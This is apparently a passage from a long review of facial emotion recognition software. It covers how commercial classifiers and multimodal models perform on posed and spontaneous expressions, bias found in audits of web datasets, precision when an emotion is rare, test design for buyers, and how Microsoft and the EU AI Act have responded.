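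If each of the software's right answers is paired with each of its wrong ones, the spontaneous clips have 16 pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in 15 of them. The posed clips have 12 pairs, and the right answer has the higher confidence in six. The software makes fewer mistakes on the posed clips, but its confidence doesn't help identify those mistakes.

Something similar could easily happen with the real clips. Happy clips are common in the spontaneous set, and a broad smile is likely to produce a confident, correct answer, while a faint or mixed expression is more likely to produce an uncertain, wrong one. Confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well when a set has both very easy and very hard clips.

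Posed expressions tend to be strong, so the software may be confident even when it is wrong. Across three posed databases, including BU-4DFE, Facet labelled more than 28% of anger clips as disgust. If it was highly confident in these labels, they would reduce the area under the ROC curve without affecting the rest of its score. Confirming this would require examining the confidence scores behind the ROC curves.

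The steeper human curve for spontaneous clips supports the conclusion that agreement among observers was a better guide to the right label on those clips than on posed ones. It does not support Dupré and colleagues' broader conclusion that spontaneous clips made it easier for people to recognise expressions accurately.

The areas also don't rank the products by accuracy. On posed clips, the only significant difference in area was between Affdex and CrowdEmotion, which came sixth and eighth in the overall ranking. Facet's area was not significantly larger than CrowdEmotion's, though its accuracy on the whole set was 13.5 percentage points higher. The areas are useful for deciding whether to discard a product's least confident answers. In the invented example, keeping only answers with confidence above 0.8 would leave three spontaneous clips, all labelled correctly, and four posed clips, one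 labelled incorrectly.

### What agreement with people can validate

People and software can get the same score while giving different answers. If each is right on 65% of clips, the share that both get right could be anywhere from 30% to 65%. To find out whether software can replace a human rater, researchers have to compare the answers clip by clip.

In the 14-database study, the researchers also compared errors by counting how often people and Facet gave each label to each emotion. The two tables had a rank correlation of 0.71. Both people and Facet often mistook fear for surprise, people in 28% of cases and Facet in 19%. Facet mistook anger for disgust about twice as often as people did (21% against 10%).

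The published test statistic fits 36 pairs of numbers, so the correlation includes the six cells for correct answers as well as the 30 for errors. Correct answers are common for both people and software. If those six cells ranked highest in both tables, the correlation would be about 0.4 even if the errors were completely unrelated. Under the same ranking, the published correlation would correspond to about 0.5 for the errors alone, a moderate match.

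A close match on individual clips would justify using the software in place of human raters on similar material with the same list of emotions, but it wouldn't make the software more objective than those raters. The paper on neutral faces calls the software "an arguably objective judge" and uses it as a standard for measuring people. But in *Reduced task adaptation and contextual awareness in autistic adults*, FaceReader 9 performed about as well as the non-autistic participants, and the researchers concluded that its results can't serve as an "objective" measure. Developers train the software on labels that people assigned, so it can pick up people's mistakes along with their skill.

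Agreement with observers is also weak evidence of what the person in a clip felt. Tcherkassof and Dupré note that researchers still debate how closely facial expressions match feelings. Software that copied observers perfectly would also copy their mistakes about feelings.

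## Web-collected datasets and newer models

Developers usually respond to low scores on spontaneous faces by training on large, more varied collections of web images and film clips. This training helps software handle new people, cameras and lighting, but there is much less evidence that it helps with spontaneous expressions. Since 2024, researchers have also tried general-purpose multimodal language models, such as GPT-4o, though published tests of these models on spontaneous laboratory video are hard to find.

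### How web and film collections are made

According to *Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning*, five widely used collections (AffectNet, ExpW, FER2013, RAF-DB and NHFI) were built from web searches, with people labelling the results. The searches drew on shared sources, so the same picture may appear in several collections. This matters when researchers train software on one collection and test it on another, because some of the test pictures may also be in the training data.

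In *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026) compared AffectNet, RAF-DB and ExpW and found that happy faces were the most common in each, followed by neutral ones. They suspect this is because people mostly upload pictures of this kind.

Other datasets draw on films. AFEW contains clips from 54 of them, and its still-image version, SFEW, uses subtitles to find particular expressions. DFEW also consists of film clips, and FERV39K adds television, talk shows and interviews. AFEW's creators argued that skilled actors are an acceptable substitute for real-life emotion because recordings of it are scarce. Film clips test software on moving heads and changing light, which most laboratory poses don't, but the expressions are still acted.

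Some web video shows spontaneous expressions. EmoReact contains clips of children, and ElderReact contains clips of older adults, both from React, a YouTube channel that films people's reactions. So the term "in the wild" covers both these reactions and stock photographs of models.

### How many web images are posed

*Auditing Facial Emotion Recognition Datasets for Posed Expressions and Racial Bias* estimates the share of posed images in AffectNet and RAF-DB. The researchers drew 381 images from AffectNet and 380 from RAF-DB, with equal numbers for each emotion label, and judged whether each was posed.

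For smiles with parted lips, the auditors used the AU6 rule, under which a smile without raised cheeks counts as posed. No comparable rule exists for other expressions, so they looked for signs of staging. They treated an image as posed if it showed a recognisable actor in a film or television scene, a single-colour background, or someone looking straight into the camera under bright artificial light.

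In the AffectNet sample, 46.5% of the expressions were judged to be posed, compared with 35.3% in the RAF-DB sample, each with a margin of error of about five percentage points.

The margins don't cover errors in the judgements. The AU6 rule misses posed smiles with raised cheeks, may misjudge faint spontaneous smiles that don't visibly raise the cheeks, and doesn't cover smiles with closed lips. The cues for other expressions describe the photograph more than the face, so a tourist frowning on request in front of a monument could pass as spontaneous, and a guest reacting to a question in a television studio could count as posed. The auditors don't report whether a second person would have made the same judgements.

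The percentages describe samples with equal numbers of each emotion, so the share of posed images could be quite different in the full collections, where happy faces dominate. But even if half of the "posed" judgements were wrong, about one image in five would still be posed, which is enough to reject the idea that web collections contain only spontaneous expressions.

The auditors conclude that scores on these collections won't represent performance in real use. They found posed and spontaneous images mixed in the training material, but left measuring accuracy separately for each kind to future work, so the audit doesn't show how much the mixture raises a score.

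### Errors by observed race

The auditors also ran two networks, one trained on RAF-DB and one on AffectNet, on photographs from FairFace. This dataset contains 108,000 photographs that observers had labelled with one of seven races. The auditors then examined a sample of 2,650 predictions and counted how many of the faces that the networks had labelled with a negative emotion (anger, sadness, contempt or disgust) were visibly smiling or neutral.

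| Observed race | Smiling | Neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 23.4% | 32.7% | 56.1% |
| Latino | 29.8% | 42.7% | 72.5% |
| Southeast Asian | 37.7% | 41.6% | 79.3% |
| East Asian | 35.6% | 47.8% | 83.4% |
| Black | 33.0% | 51.2% | 84.2% |
| Indian | 35.2% | 53.9% | 89.1% |

The auditors judged at least 56% of the negative labels on White faces to be wrong, compared with 84% on Black faces. Every other group had a significantly higher share of neutral faces than White people did, and the share for Middle Eastern people was 51.4%. Four groups also had a significantly higher share of smiling faces than White people, but Latino and Middle Eastern people did not.

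These figures are shares of the networks' answers, like precision, rather than accuracy rates by group, so they depend on how common each expression is in the photographs. Unbiased software would produce the same share for every group, as the auditors assume, only if each group's photographs contained the same mix of expressions. If FairFace has fewer real frowns among its photographs of Indian people, a network with the same error rates for every group would still score lower for them. Separating bias in the networks from differences in the photographs would require the true expression for a random sample of each group, including the faces that the networks labelled as happy.

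The gaps are still large enough to be a concern if such software is used for security or job interviews, two uses the auditors mention. Under-representation of people with the darkest skin tones may contribute, since they appeared in only 4% of the images the auditors sampled from the training collections.

### Training on one collection and testing on another

Researchers normally train and test a network on different pictures from the same collection. These pictures share a source and labelling habits, so the score is weak evidence of how the network will do on pictures from elsewhere. Jamróz and colleagues trained three specialised networks on each of three web collections, then tested every version on all three collections. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the best network, POSTER++.

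| Trained on | Tested on AffectNet | Tested on RAF-DB | Tested on ExpW |
|---|---|---|---|
| AffectNet | 67% | 75% | 54% |
| RAF-DB | 49% | 92% | 52% |
| ExpW | 42% | 77% | 73% |

The version trained on RAF-DB fell from 92% on that dataset to 49% on AffectNet. Much of that 43-point drop reflects the difficulty of AffectNet, where even the version trained on it reached only 67%. The remaining 18 points come from training on a different dataset from the one used for testing.

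The version trained on AffectNet scored higher on RAF-DB (75%) than on AffectNet (67%), but it was still 17 points behind the version trained on RAF-DB. Across all three networks, versions trained on a different collection from the one used for testing scored an average of 17 points lower than versions trained on the same collection, with gaps ranging from 5 to 26 points.

All three collections consist of web images with the same seven labels, so this loss occurs without any planned change from posed to spontaneous faces. Jamróz and colleagues conclude that the average face labelled with a given emotion differs between collections because each team of annotators has its own conventions. ExpW contains so many neutral faces that POSTER++ overused the neutral label after training on it. The model classified 73% of ExpW's own test images correctly, but its macro F1 score, which weights all emotions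 equally, was only 0.50.

Models don't always score lower when tested on a different dataset from the one they were trained on. Eing and colleagues trained models on CREMA-D and tested them on RAVDESS, where they had a pooled rate of 75.6%, compared with 72.9% for models trained on RAVDESS itself. CREMA-D has no "calm" or "surprise" label, so the researchers had to leave out or merge some answers, and the two scores may not reflect equally hard tasks. Both datasets also consist of videos of actors performing for a camera, so we would expect training to carry over well.

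### Web training and spontaneous faces

*Evaluating Facial Expression Recognition Datasets for Deep Learning* covers 24 collections of all three kinds of material. The researchers trained two types of neural network five times on each collection, for a total of 240 networks, and tested every network on every collection. They measured performance with the F1 score. Random guessing among seven labels would score about 0.14.

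The study uses three measures. "Local similarity" is the average score of networks trained and tested on the same collection. "Global similarity" is the average score of those networks on the other 23 collections. "Paired similarity" is the score on collection B after training on collection A, divided by the score on B after training on B. A value of 1 means that networks score equally well on B after training on either collection.

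| Collection | Material | Score on itself | Average score on the other 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RaFD | Posed | 0.98 | 0.45 |
| CK+ | Posed | 0.94 | 0.41 |
| BU-4DFE | Posed | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| RAF-DB | Web | 0.76 | 0.46 |
| FER2013 | Web | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| AffectNet | Web | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| EmoReact | Spontaneous | 0.48 | 0.10 |
| LIRIS-CSE | Spontaneous | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| BioVidEmo | Spontaneous | 0.36 | 0.20 |
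| ElderReact | Spontaneous | 0.22 | 0.17 |

Networks trained on posed expressions did very well on other posed expressions but poorly on other kinds of pictures. AffectNet was hard to learn, but networks trained on it did better on other datasets than those trained on any other collection. The researchers recommend large web collections, despite the labelling errors in them, for software that has to work in uncontrolled conditions.

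However, 13 of the 23 collections used to test the AffectNet networks contain posed laboratory expressions, so the average of 0.61 mainly shows that training on web images prepares networks well for posed faces. AffectNet's paired similarity with RaFD was above 0.90, so the networks trained on AffectNet scored at least 0.89 on those posed faces. Only FE-Test and MMI had paired similarities above 1 with any outside training set, so the AffectNet networks can't have scored more than 0.48 on EmoReact, 0.43 on LIRIS-CSE, 0.36 on BioVidEmo or 0.22 on ElderReact.

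A gap of at least 40 points between posed and spontaneous faces, after training on the largest web collection, is strong evidence that such training doesn't solve the problem by itself. But the study's design accounts for part of the gap. The networks processed still frames, and the researchers cut most of the spontaneous clips into five evenly spaced frames that all carried the clip's label. A frame taken before the person started to smile would still be labeled as happiness. For CK+ and MMI, two posed video collections, the researchers chose frames that showed either the expression or a neutral face.

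Age also differs. EmoReact and LIRIS-CSE show children and ElderReact shows older people, while 55% of all images in the study show people between 20 and 40. BioVidEmo has adults of many ages, but they wore electrode caps to measure brain activity. A fairer test would use video networks and people of the same age in both conditions.

### General models on web images

Multimodal language models can attempt the task without face-specific training, by choosing from a list of emotions supplied with a picture. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models this way in *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models*. Their benchmark, FERBench, has 11,072 still images from the test portions of RAF-DB, FER+, AffectNet and SFEW. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models and for UniFER-7B, a specialised model that the team built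 afterwards.

| Model | RAF-DB | FER+ | AffectNet | SFEW (film stills) | All images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 73.0% | 68.3% | 48.3% | 47.1% | 61.6% |
| LLaVA-Next-34B | 77.9% | 71.3% | 40.8% | 48.0% | 61.2% |
| InternVL3-38B | 78.7% | 66.3% | 43.9% | 44.6% | 60.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 66.8% | 58.0% | 50.5% | 43.9% | 57.2% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 23.1% | 35.1% | 13.3% | 18.3% | 23.2% |
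| UniFER-7B (specialised) | 88.7% | 76.5% | 48.5% | 52.7% | 68.8% |

Larger models weren't consistently better. InternVL3 scored 60.6% with 8 billion parameters and 57.8% with 78 billion. QVQ, which was trained to reason at length, scored one point lower than the model it was built on.

GPT-5's score of 13.3% on AffectNet is so low that it probably doesn't measure the model's ability to recognise expressions. The test set has equal numbers of pictures for eight labels, so a program that always answered "neutral" would get 12.5%. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5 and the older GPT-4o tended to answer "neutral" for poor-quality pictures, which they attribute to the models' limited ability to make out blurred faces. But that doesn't explain why GPT-5 scored highest on FER+, which has the smallest pictures (48 by 48 pixels), or why GPT-4o had outscored most people on photographs of eyes.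 The way the models received the pictures or the instructions may have contributed, so these results are a poor basis for ranking OpenAI's models against Google's.

The per-emotion results follow the order familiar from commercial classifiers. The table gives F1 scores.

| Emotion | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Surprise | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.03 |
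| Neutral | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| Sadness | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| Anger | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Fear | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Disgust | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.01 |
| Contempt | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

Happiness again has by far the highest F1 score, and contempt, on which annotators also agree poorly, has the lowest. This order partly reflects how often each emotion appears in the test set, because F1 includes precision and so tends to be lower for rare emotions.

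### General models against specialised ones

A specialised network has a clear advantage on a collection it has trained on, but the advantage disappears when it has trained on a different one. The table combines the results of Jamróz and colleagues, given as the range across their three networks, with the FERBench scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Test collection | Specialised, trained on this collection | Specialised, trained on another web collection | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
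|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB | 76–92% | 62–77% | 73% |
| AffectNet | 62–67% | 40–49% | 48% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did about as well as the better specialised networks do on unfamiliar pictures, even though it chose among eight labels on AffectNet and they chose among seven. For a buyer whose material doesn't match any public collection, the middle column is the more relevant comparison, and a general model may be as good a choice as a specialised one. However, the general models were trained on huge amounts of web data that could include some of these pictures, in which case the collections would be more familiar to them than they seem.

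The scores on AffectNet are also closer to the ceiling than they look, because its annotators often disagreed.

Further training on faces raises a general model's score. Zhang and colleagues built UniFER-7B from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that scored 53.8% on FERBench. They first trained it on about 229,000 examples of written reasoning that led from a face to its label, then rewarded it for correct answers on about 359,000 labelled images. The first stage raised its score to 67.0% and the second to 68.8%. The gain was 26 points on RAF-DB but only 13 on AffectNet, where UniFER-7B remained behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The training images came from public datasets, so the model had probably learned the labelling conventions of some of the collections in the test.

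Pandey and colleagues saw a similar gain on film clips from DFEW, where Qwen3-VL's class-averaged rate rose 13.5 points after training. They had also changed the prompts, so training may not explain the whole gain. Neither team tested its improved model on spontaneous recordings.

### General models on video

Unlike still images, video captures the timing of an expression. For *MME-Emotion*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) assembled 6,500 clips from public collections and grouped them into eight tasks, including emotion recognition "in the lab" and "in the wild". They tested 20 models, using one language model to extract the emotion from each written answer and another to compare it with the label. On a sample of 100 questions, the automated scores closely matched those of five human experts.

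Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best overall recognition score, 39.3%, and the average was 29.4%. It got 36.7% on the in-the-wild task but 22.6% on the lab task, and most of the other models also did worse on the lab task. The researchers suggest that the models had learned mainly from in-the-wild material.

This reverses the usual pattern for commercial classifiers, which do best on controlled recordings. But the two tasks use different collections and different emotions (9 in the lab task and 15 in the other), so the gap may not come from the setting. Lab recordings can also be posed, since actors record in laboratories too, so the gap can't be treated as a difference between posed and spontaneous expressions.

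Audio-Reasoner, which cannot process video, was the most accurate model on the lab task, at 32.6%. Its lead suggests that the voices in these clips carried information that the models processing the faces couldn't use. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the OpenAI models received no sound.

Results for 2026 models don't show a clear improvement. *Chehre* (2026) compares six models on short videos, giving each model 32 evenly spaced frames per video and a list of expressions that included "none". Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.435 and OpenAI's later GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.427. These scores appear to be the share of videos for which the model's top choice was right. *Chehre* describes overall accuracy as low. GPT-5.6-Terra ran with its reasoning turned off, so it may be able to score higher. The paper's subtitle calls the dataset "emoji-prompted", which suggests that people made faces to match emoji. If so, the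 clips are posed, and low scores on them suggest that the models would also do poorly on harder material.

A model's score can also depend on how researchers extract its answers. Several models in FERBench didn't put their answers in the requested format, so Zhang and colleagues searched the text for them. The subtitle of *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models going "from below to above expert agreement" on fine-grained facial emotion.

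The title attributes the earlier, lower scores to grading the text a model writes. If that holds for the benchmarks above, their figures are too low for some models, but that wouldn't show how the models perform on spontaneous faces.

### Posed against spontaneous for current software

The table lists which kinds of material researchers have used to test each kind of software.

| Software | Posed recordings | Web images or film clips | Spontaneous recordings | Posed and spontaneous in one study |
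|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial classifiers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for products from around 2020 |
| Networks trained on web images | Yes | Yes | Yes, as still frames | Yes, as still frames |
| General multimodal models | Yes, acted clips | Yes | None found | None found |

The direct comparisons of commercial classifiers on posed and spontaneous expressions are the eight-product test and the 14-database study. Several of the products they tested have since changed or left the market. The 2026 test of AFFDEX used only spontaneous recordings, so it has no posed score.

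Benchmarks for general models include FERBench, which consists of web images and film stills, and DFEW, which consists of film clips. Both mix posed and acted faces with an unknown number of spontaneous ones, and neither labels which faces are spontaneous. A model could therefore score well on them and still do much worse on spontaneous faces than on posed or acted ones, and a low score wouldn't prove that such a gap exists.

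Researchers could fill this gap by giving a general model the 937 existing clips from BU-4DFE and UT-Dallas, with the same six labels, and comparing its answers with those of the eight products and the 14 observers. They would have to report results for each emotion separately in the spontaneous half, because happiness is both the most common emotion there and the one the Gemini models recognise best.

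## Using a classifier outside the benchmark

A shop camera, or a webcam pointed at someone watching an advertisement, mostly records faces that show no particular emotion. Every clip in the eight-product test showed one of six emotions, and every clip in the 2026 test of AFFDEX showed one of five. Those scores measure how often the software picks the right emotion when a person shows one of them, but a buyer using the software needs to know how likely an answer such as "fear" is to be right.

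### Neutral faces

A classifier that must choose among six emotions can't get a neutral face right. *A Cross-Corpus Evaluation on Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expressions* labeled each clip with the emotion that had the highest average score, however low that score was. If a neutral face averaged 3 out of 100 for sadness and less for the other emotions, it would be labeled sadness. Every neutral clip would produce one false positive, so the six emotions' false positive rates on neutral clips would add up to 100%, an average of about 17% each.

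Developers can keep a classifier from assigning an emotion to a neutral face by adding a neutral output or by setting a minimum score below which the software gives no answer. CrowdEmotion's FaceVideo, for example, recognised neutral as well as the six emotions, according to Dupré and colleagues. Their test compared only the six emotions, so handling neutral faces correctly did not improve a product's score.

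Software with a neutral label recognised 90% of neutral photographs in one comparison with people. The people in those photographs were posing for a camera. Someone reading, chewing or talking also shows no particular emotion, but their face moves, and the software may mistake some of those movements for action units. The error rate on ordinary footage is therefore probably above 10%. Even at 10%, if 700 of the 720 five-second clips in an hour of video were neutral, the software would report about 70 emotions that nobody had shown.

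### Precision when an emotion is rare

Precision, the share of the software's "fear" answers that are correct, depends on how common fear is in the footage. If *π* is the share of clips that show fear, then

precision = (TPR × *π*) / (TPR × *π* + FPR × (1 − *π*)).

The top of the fraction is the share of all clips that the software correctly labels as fear. The bottom is that share plus the share it wrongly labels as fear.

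AFFDEX had a true positive rate of 16% and a false positive rate of 7% for fear. One clip in five showed fear, so in 1,000 clips with that mix, the software would detect 32 of the 200 fearful clips and wrongly label 56 of the other 800 as fearful, for a precision of 36%. If only one clip in fifty showed fear, it would detect about three of the 20 fearful clips and wrongly label about 69 of the other 980, for a precision of 4.5%.

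The table applies the formula to all five emotions in the AFFDEX test.

| Emotion | Precision if 1 clip in 5 shows it | 1 in 20 | 1 in 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 70% | 33% | 16% |
| Fear | 36% | 11% | 4.5% |
| Surprise | 36% | 11% | 4.5% |
| Happiness | 36% | 10% | 4.3% |
| Disgust | 29% | 8% | 3.3% |

Fear and surprise have the same precision because the true positive rate is about 2.3 times the false positive rate for both. When the software names an emotion, the odds that the clip shows it are multiplied by that ratio. The odds that a clip shows fear are 1 to 49 before the software answers. An answer of "fear" raises them to 2.3 to 49, which makes fear about twice as likely but still very unlikely.

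If one clip in fifty shows fear, a classifier's true positive rate would have to be 49 times its false positive rate for half of its "fear" answers to be right. A product that found every fearful clip could mislabel only 2% of the other clips as fearful. One that found 16% of the fearful clips, as AFFDEX did, could mislabel only 0.3% of the others.

An accuracy figure, the share of clips the software classifies correctly, can hide all of this. If one clip in fifty shows fear, AFFDEX's rates would give an accuracy of 91% for detecting fear, while a program that never answered "fear" would be right 98% of the time.

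These estimates are rough. The classifier identified fear in 8 of 50 fear clips and gave false alarms on 14 of 200 other clips. The Wilson interval is 8% to 29% for the true positive rate and 4% to 11% for the false positive rate. If one clip in fifty shows fear, precision is about 12% at the most favourable ends of both intervals and about 1.5% at the least favourable ends.

The false positive rate also comes only from clips that showed other emotions, because the test included no neutral ones. Software with a good neutral output might raise fewer false alarms on ordinary footage. If its false positive rate for fear on that footage were a quarter of the measured rate, precision would rise to about 16% when one clip in fifty shows fear. Only a test on such footage can establish the real figure.

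### What a test for a particular use needs

Test footage should come from the place where the software will run, with the same cameras, lighting and activities. If the test leaves out dark or blurred recordings, its score will be based on clearer footage than the buyer's cameras produce.

A random sample of this footage will contain neutral faces in their natural proportion but few examples of rare emotions. If one clip in fifty shows fear, a sample of 1,000 clips will include about 20 fearful ones, and a true positive rate of 50% measured on 20 clips has a margin of error of about 20 points. The testers can instead measure the true positive rate on a second sample, chosen to contain many fearful clips. They can then use the random sample to estimate the false positive rate and the share of clips that show fear, and combine the three numbers in the formula. People who search footage for fear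 tend to find the obvious cases, which are also easier for the software, so the second sample can make the true positive rate look too high.

Showing that false alarms are rare takes many clips. If the software raises none on *n* independent clips, its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 0.3%, the software must therefore raise no false alarms on about 1,000 clips. The clips should come from many different people, since ten clips of one person are likely to repeat the same error.

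The source of the labels has to fit the claim the buyer wants to make. A panel of viewers can label whether a customer looked annoyed, but to label whether the customer was annoyed, the testers have to ask the customer soon afterwards. For a claim about movement, such as how often people smiled, a trained coder can check the video.

The testers should report the true and false positive rates for each emotion, with confidence intervals, both overall and by gender, age and ethnicity. Public databases are little help with these breakdowns. Gender was the only personal characteristic recorded consistently across the five databases in the AFFDEX test, so the researchers couldn't compare results by age or ethnicity.

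Poor image quality can also cause differences in results between groups. According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, some errors in its face-matching service that had looked like unfairness came from poor image quality, which can be concentrated in particular demographic groups. A buyer whose cameras record darker skin badly would have a real problem even if the software worked equally well on good pictures of every group.

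Comparing the software with a simple baseline shows whether it is worth buying. For rare emotions, the testers can use a program that always outputs "neutral". For happiness, a smile detector is harder to beat, since AFFDEX's happiness score depends mostly on raised lip corners. An advertiser can also compare the software with a one-question survey, which costs little and asks about the feeling directly.

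The product version has to stay the same from the test to actual use, and the testers should record the settings too. A web service can change without the customer installing anything. Version numbers are a poor guide, since the 2020 test used Affdex 3.4.1 and the 2026 test used an AFFDEX numbered 1.0.

Finally, the buyer needs a rule for when the software should withhold an answer, such as a minimum score. Suppose a higher minimum halved AFFDEX's true positive rate for fear to 8% and cut its false positive rate to 0.5%. If one clip in fifty showed fear, precision would rise from 4.5% to 25%, but the software would miss 92% of the fearful clips. The testers should choose the minimum on one part of the footage and measure the results on another, because a minimum tuned to one set of clips will usually do worse on new clips. They should also report how often the software withheld an answer.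 Treating a withheld answer as "no emotion" would defeat the purpose of the rule, because "no emotion" is also an answer.

### Many viewers and one person

Software that is often wrong about individuals can still be useful for comparing groups. Suppose one advertisement amuses 30% of its viewers and another amuses 20%. Software with AFFDEX's rates for happiness (94% true positives and 42.5% false positives) would label 58% of the first audience and 53% of the second as happy.

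Both figures are far too high, but they are in the right order. With 1,000 viewers for each advertisement, the software would order the two correctly about 99% of the time, and with 100 viewers each, about 77% of the time. A researcher who knows the true and false positive rates can recover the true shares by subtracting the false positive rate from the labelled share and dividing by the difference between the two rates. For the first advertisement, that is (57.95 − 42.5) / (94 − 42.5), or 30%.

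The same software is not useful for judging a single viewer, because if it labels someone in the first audience as happy, the chance that the advertisement amused them is 49%.

Larger audiences reduce random errors but not systematic ones. If the second audience smiled more for reasons unrelated to the advertisement, the false positive rate for that group might be 49%. The software would then label 58% of each audience as happy, however many people took part. Advertisers can reduce this risk by assigning viewers to the two advertisements at random and filming them in the same conditions.

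Recording one person for longer doesn't replace recording many people. In the AFFDEX test, the lowered brow (AU4) accounted for 44% of the weight for sadness. If a job candidate's brows sit low at rest and the software classifies this as AU4, it could score the candidate as sad throughout the interview. An hour of video would repeat the error thousands of times, so the average score would look very certain but still be wrong.

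In policing, the event that matters is rare and a false alarm can do great harm. Suppose that one in 200 people whom officers stop is about to attack them, and that a hypothetical detector flags 80% of these people and 10% of the others. Only about 4% of the people it flags would be about to attack. With AFFDEX's rates for fear, the share would be about 1%, because its true positive rate is far lower and its false positive rate only slightly lower. An audit of two networks trained on web images suggested that the rates may also differ by race.

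Teachers may want to detect boredom and confusion, which aren't among the six emotions. Classroom software would have to add those labels and show that faces reveal them. Teachers can also ask pupils whether they are bored or confused.

### What the vendors did

Microsoft no longer sells the emotion output of its Face service, which came fifth in the 2020 test. In June 2022, it announced that it would retire the parts of Face that inferred emotional states, gender, age, smiles, facial hair, hair and makeup. New customers lost access on 21 June 2022, and existing ones had until 30 June 2023.

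Microsoft's three reasons specific to emotions were privacy, the lack of an agreed definition of "emotions", and the inability to generalise the link between expression and feeling across uses, regions and groups of people. It added that open access to software that predicts sensitive attributes could lead to stereotyping, discrimination or unfair denial of services. The third reason closely matches the research on faces and feelings. A higher benchmark score would not have resolved that problem, because the score measures agreement with labels.

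The withdrawal was narrower than some headlines suggested. According to Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* (2022), it applied only to the Azure Face service, and Microsoft made a much weaker commitment about its other emotion systems, promising to analyse them carefully. Microsoft also kept the technology for people with disabilities, in applications such as Seeing AI. Customers who lost the Face output can now show a picture to a general multimodal model and ask it to choose an emotion from a list.

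Facet, the most accurate of the eight products, had already left the market after Apple bought its developer. Neither withdrawal resulted from a poor test result, and some lower-scoring products, including AFFDEX and MorphCast's, stayed on sale. FaceReader, which came second, has been updated from version 7 to at least version 9.

### The EU ban at work and in education

The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers both selling a system for that purpose and using it. It has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

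Lawmakers gave their reasons in a section of the preamble, the European Commission's *Recital 44*. They had "serious concerns about the scientific basis" of such systems, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even one person's expressions vary. The recital lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability as key shortcomings, which correspond to three of the four criteria that Barrett and her co-authors set out in 2019. It also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, where a wrong label could lead to unfair treatment.

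The European Commission explains how it interprets the ban in its *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice gives the authoritative interpretation (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). The table gives some of the Commission's examples.

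| Setting | Within the ban | Outside the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Call centre | Tracking employees' anger | Tracking customers' anger |
| Supermarket | Tracking employees' happiness | Detecting a customer who seems about to commit a robbery, with safeguards and without tracking employees |
| Hiring | Any emotion recognition, including during probation | – |
| Online exam | Detecting anxiety | Following eye movements to catch cheating |
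| Language-learning app | An app that a school requires its students to use | The same app outside an educational institution |
| Dangerous machinery | Using the stress data to assess performance | Measuring stress that poses a specific danger |

The Commission interprets the exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic use requires a certified medical device, and an employer can't rely on the medical exception to look for burnout or depression among staff. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft doesn't count. Fatigue and pain aren't emotions under the Act, so the ban doesn't cover systems that warn drowsy drivers.

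In the Commission's reading, observing that a person is smiling isn't emotion recognition, but concluding that the person is happy is. AFFDEX goes from the smile to happiness in a single step. An employer could use the same camera and measurements to count smiles and stay outside the ban, provided that nobody used the count to infer how staff felt. That condition may be hard to enforce, because few employers would count smiles for any other purpose. Still, the distinction fits the evidence well, because software can detect a smile much more reliably than it can tell why someone is smiling.

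Other boundaries are less clear. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, a later post in the same series, asks whether the ban covers a product that can infer emotions but has another main purpose, such as a meeting transcriber. It also finds no clear line between mood and emotion. The ban mentions only emotions, while the Act's definition of emotion recognition systems also includes intentions. The Dutch data protection authority reads the ban as covering intentions too, and as extending to home working, distance learning and recruitment.

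By February 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum had found no announced enforcement of the AI Act's prohibitions. The closest precedent is a 2022 case about voices, in which the Hungarian data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken EU data protection law by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees in recorded speech. The authority ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions, and stressed that employees needed separate consideration because of their subordinate position. Regulators could therefore act against such software before the AI Act existed, and they can still use data protection law against uses that the ban doesn't cover.

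### High-risk uses and the new dates

Outside work and education, the Act permits emotion recognition but classes it as high-risk. Vendors and users of high-risk systems have duties that include risk management, data quality, human oversight and monitoring. In May 2026, the Commission published draft guidance on which systems are high-risk and opened it for consultation.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include in the high-risk class police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" and cameras that screen people in a concert crowd for an aggressive mood. The class also includes software that measures players' excitement and frustration to improve a game, call-centre software that detects customers' anger, and a smartwatch that tells its wearer how they feel. It excludes driver-drowsiness systems and a broadcaster's count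 of its presenters' smiles.

Game testing closely resembles advertising research, where companies also film reactions to improve a product, so advertising tests that infer emotions from faces would probably count as high-risk too. The draft thus puts software that averages many players' reactions in the same class as a police camera used to judge one person, although errors do far more harm with the police camera. The classification depends on what the software infers and from what data, so the watch counts as high-risk even if only the wearer sees the result.

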